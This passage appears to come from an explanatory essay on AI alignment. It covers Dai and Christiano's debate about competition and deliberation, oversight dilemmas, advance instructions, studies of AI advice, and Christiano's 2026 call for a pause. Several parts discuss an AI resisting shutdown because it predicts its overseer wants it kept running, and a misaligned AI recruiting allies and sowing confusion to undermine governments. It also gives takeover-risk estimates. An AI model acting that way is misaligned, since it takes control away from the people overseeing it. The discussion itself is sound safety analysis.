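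Dai and Christiano disagreed about how much of the future's potential value people would lose by deliberating badly. Dai guessed more than half. Christiano guessed 10% from mistakes that the wisest people alive today could avoid, and another 10% from mistakes that are harder to avoid. He thought competition might halve the first loss but do little to reduce the second. By his estimates, removing competition would lose about 5% of the future's value, which he could accept in exchange for time to think.

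Neither Dai nor Christiano has much evidence. Dai admits he can't show directly that societies backslide permanently, and relies on examples such as friends who became certain that the 2020 US election had been stolen. Christiano argues that the worst historical cases usually involved violence or insecure property, which his plan would remove. But past examples are weak evidence for either view, because no society has lived for decades with secure wealth, no rivals, and AIs that do all the competing.

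Christiano's greatest concern here is that people will use AI to make a mistaken view permanent, so he would restrict some kinds of binding commitment. Bob wants Alice's promise to be unbreakable, which requires the kind of commitment Christiano would restrict.

### When the AI has to ask

Another commenter objected that competition keeps producing situations in which an AI can't tell what its overseer wants. Suppose Bob's AI starts paying the rent of everyone in a town in return for long-term political support. Alice's AI could do the same elsewhere, but Alice has never considered whether this is generosity or bribery. During the month she needs to decide, Bob's AI signs up fifty towns.

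Alice now faces the same problem as the Hamburg director. If her AI asks her, she has to decide before Bob wins too many towns. If it doesn't ask, it may do something in her name that she would have found repugnant. If it holds back whenever it is unsure, Bob's AI can gain ground by inventing moves that are hard to judge, and rivals have a strong reason to look for them.

The AI could try to predict what Alice would say after thinking it over. Christiano relies on something like this in his replies to Dai. He wants an AI to follow the preferences a person would have on reflection, including the preference that it "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want". The person needn't understand every step, because an even more capable AI would help train the first one and would know which resources are useful.

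Dai saw a fundamental tension in this. An AI that defers to its overseer even when the overseer is wrong will lose to one that doesn't. An AI that acts on predictions of what its overseer would want after reflection can compete, but it might predict that the overseer would want it to keep running, and so resist being switched off. Christiano replied that people may want to require AIs to always accept correction, in case the predictions are wrong. That seems right while nobody can check the predictions, but it means some questions still have to wait for Alice to decide.

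In 2018, Dai raised a related worry that aligned AIs, while sincerely trying to help, could lead people into situations that their values can't handle. A machine-learning system trained on one kind of data can fail badly on another, and Dai suspects that human moral judgement fails in the same way. An AI searching for arguments that convince its overseer might also find one that is extremely persuasive but wrong.

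Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, replied that explicit reasoning has served people well in conditions very unlike those in which humans evolved. Dai accepted that such reasoning might reach the right answer given enough time and friendly discussion, but thought it could go wrong for long periods first. New situations would arrive faster under what MacAskill and Moorhouse call asymmetric acceleration, while that discussion would stay as slow as before. Shielding people from competition doesn't prevent this if their own AIs keep changing the world around them.

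### Instructions written in advance

An overseer who can't think faster can make some decisions in advance. For example, when British prime ministers take office, they write letters telling the commanders of the country's nuclear-armed submarines what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. Because no attack is under way, they have time to take advice and think the decision over. When a prime minister leaves office, officials destroy the letters unopened so that no commander follows a former prime minister's instructions.

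Germany's experience in 1914 shows what can go wrong. On 1 August, Kaiser Wilhelm II briefly believed that Britain might keep France out of the war, and told his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, to send the whole army east against Russia. Moltke answered that nobody could improvise the deployment of a million men. The year before, the army had stopped updating its plan for a war in the east, and its only current plan began with an attack in the west.

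AI could have kept the eastern plan and hundreds of others up to date with little effort, but people would still have to approve them. If an AI drafts 1,000 plans and a cabinet spends an hour on each, the review takes 25 weeks at 40 hours a week. The cabinet could start with the plans it is most likely to need, or approve general limits, such as a ban on firing first, instead of detailed plans. If it approves plans based only on their summaries, it lets the AI write its policy.

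For events that nobody foresaw, the most useful instruction is probably to choose the action that is easiest to reverse and ask for guidance. The AI in Hamburg could book refundable space. Alice's AI could offer towns a month's rent without asking for political support, which would cost her some money and gain her less than Bob's method gains him. Christiano's proposal is a very broad standing instruction to gather influence, keep the user safe and leave the rest to the user. It covers almost everything, so the AI has to interpret it constantly.

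### AI advisers

AI advice can shorten deliberation, but people may stop thinking too early. Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School tested this with 1,372 people in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026). Participants worked on puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. They could consult an AI, which Shaw and Nave had secretly set to answer some puzzles correctly and others incorrectly.

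Participants consulted the AI on more than half of the puzzles. In the first experiment, when the AI was right, their accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than that of people without AI, and when it was wrong, 15 points lower. Using the AI also made people more confident, even on puzzles where it had misled them.

A second experiment added time pressure, which made people less accurate when they worked without AI. Correct AI answers made up for some of that loss, but wrong ones still lowered accuracy. In a third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid people for correct answers and told them how they had done. This helped, but people still followed the AI when it was wrong.

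The first experiment's figures imply that using the AI raises average accuracy as long as the AI is right more than about 38% of the time. Current models do far better than that on most questions, so an overseer in a hurry is usually right to consult one. The confidence is more worrying, because someone who feels sure of a wrong answer sees little reason to keep thinking and decides too soon. Participants could also have worked out the correct answers to the puzzles in a minute or two, whereas a cabinet deciding whether to grant AIs political rights can't check its answer that way.

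Groups that rely on the same AI also share its errors. If five ministers all follow its advice, they will all be wrong when it is, much as two people reviewing a target will both miss a mistake in the database they share.

Designers can make people think before they see the advice, for example by requiring them to give their own answer first. In a 2021 experiment, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos found that people relied less on wrong AI suggestions with such designs, but disliked the ones that worked best. Such designs also use up some of the time the advice was supposed to save.

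AI may be more useful for helping people agree. In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported on a system that reads each person's opinion on a political question and drafts a statement for the whole group. Members criticise the draft and the system revises it. In experiments with more than 5,000 people in Britain, participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards. The revised statements reflected minority objections as well as the majority's view.

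Reaching agreement is often the slowest part of deliberation, as it was in Hamburg. An AI can draft a statement in seconds and run many groups at once. But the experiment didn't show that the groups reached better conclusions, and its participants, unlike Alice and Bob, had nothing to gain by misleading one another. Alice and Bob would also have to agree first on whose AI writes the drafts.

### Christiano's call for a pause in 2026

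Christiano's proposal depends on aligned AI, and by late 2026 he doubted developers would have it in time. In his September *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he put the risk of catastrophic loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years. He thought fully automating AI research could bring more algorithmic progress within six months than the field had made in almost a decade.

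By November he was more alarmed. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him telling a Toronto audience that an AI takeover within three years is "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. In an interview published on 16 November, he put the risk over the next year at closer to 10% than 1%. These figures are his personal judgements. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he pointed to the hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems had produced in about a month, and to METR's findings on Anthropic.

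Christiano wants AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms for now. Constantin reports that his main reason is weak security, which he thinks would take months to fix, possibly six to twelve. Unsophisticated intruders had recently got into systems at OpenAI and Anthropic. Patel (2026) explains in *Paul Christiano* that if China could steal a superintelligent AI halfway through an intelligence explosion, American companies would no longer be able to slow down, even if they saw their own models going wrong. A pause now would therefore protect the chance to pause later, when people might need it more.

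In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Christiano wants the pause to last until both alignment and security are ready. That could take much longer than a year. Christiano told Patel that no current approach to alignment has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence.

This pause would be narrower than the one Christiano set aside in 2021. Alice and Bob would have had to stop everything that might give either an advantage, whereas the companies would stop one kind of research and keep selling their products. Rivals would still have to wait for each other. Christiano, speaking as a private citizen, thinks a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on one, but he admits that few people share his view.

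The call for a pause changes the order of events more than the aim. The 2021 idea was that AIs would compete while people deliberated. Now people first have to decide, with little time, whether to keep building AIs they may not be able to control. A misaligned AI could also make that decision take longer. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports Christiano's warning that such an AI could recruit human allies and set people with conflicting goals against each other. If a government then tried to shut it down, the public might not be able to tell whether the AI, the government or a technology company was to blame.

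If a pause did produce aligned AI, Alice and Bob could leave the competition to it. They would still need to make their first promises before either could tell who was winning, and Dai's doubts about how well they would think afterward would still apply.
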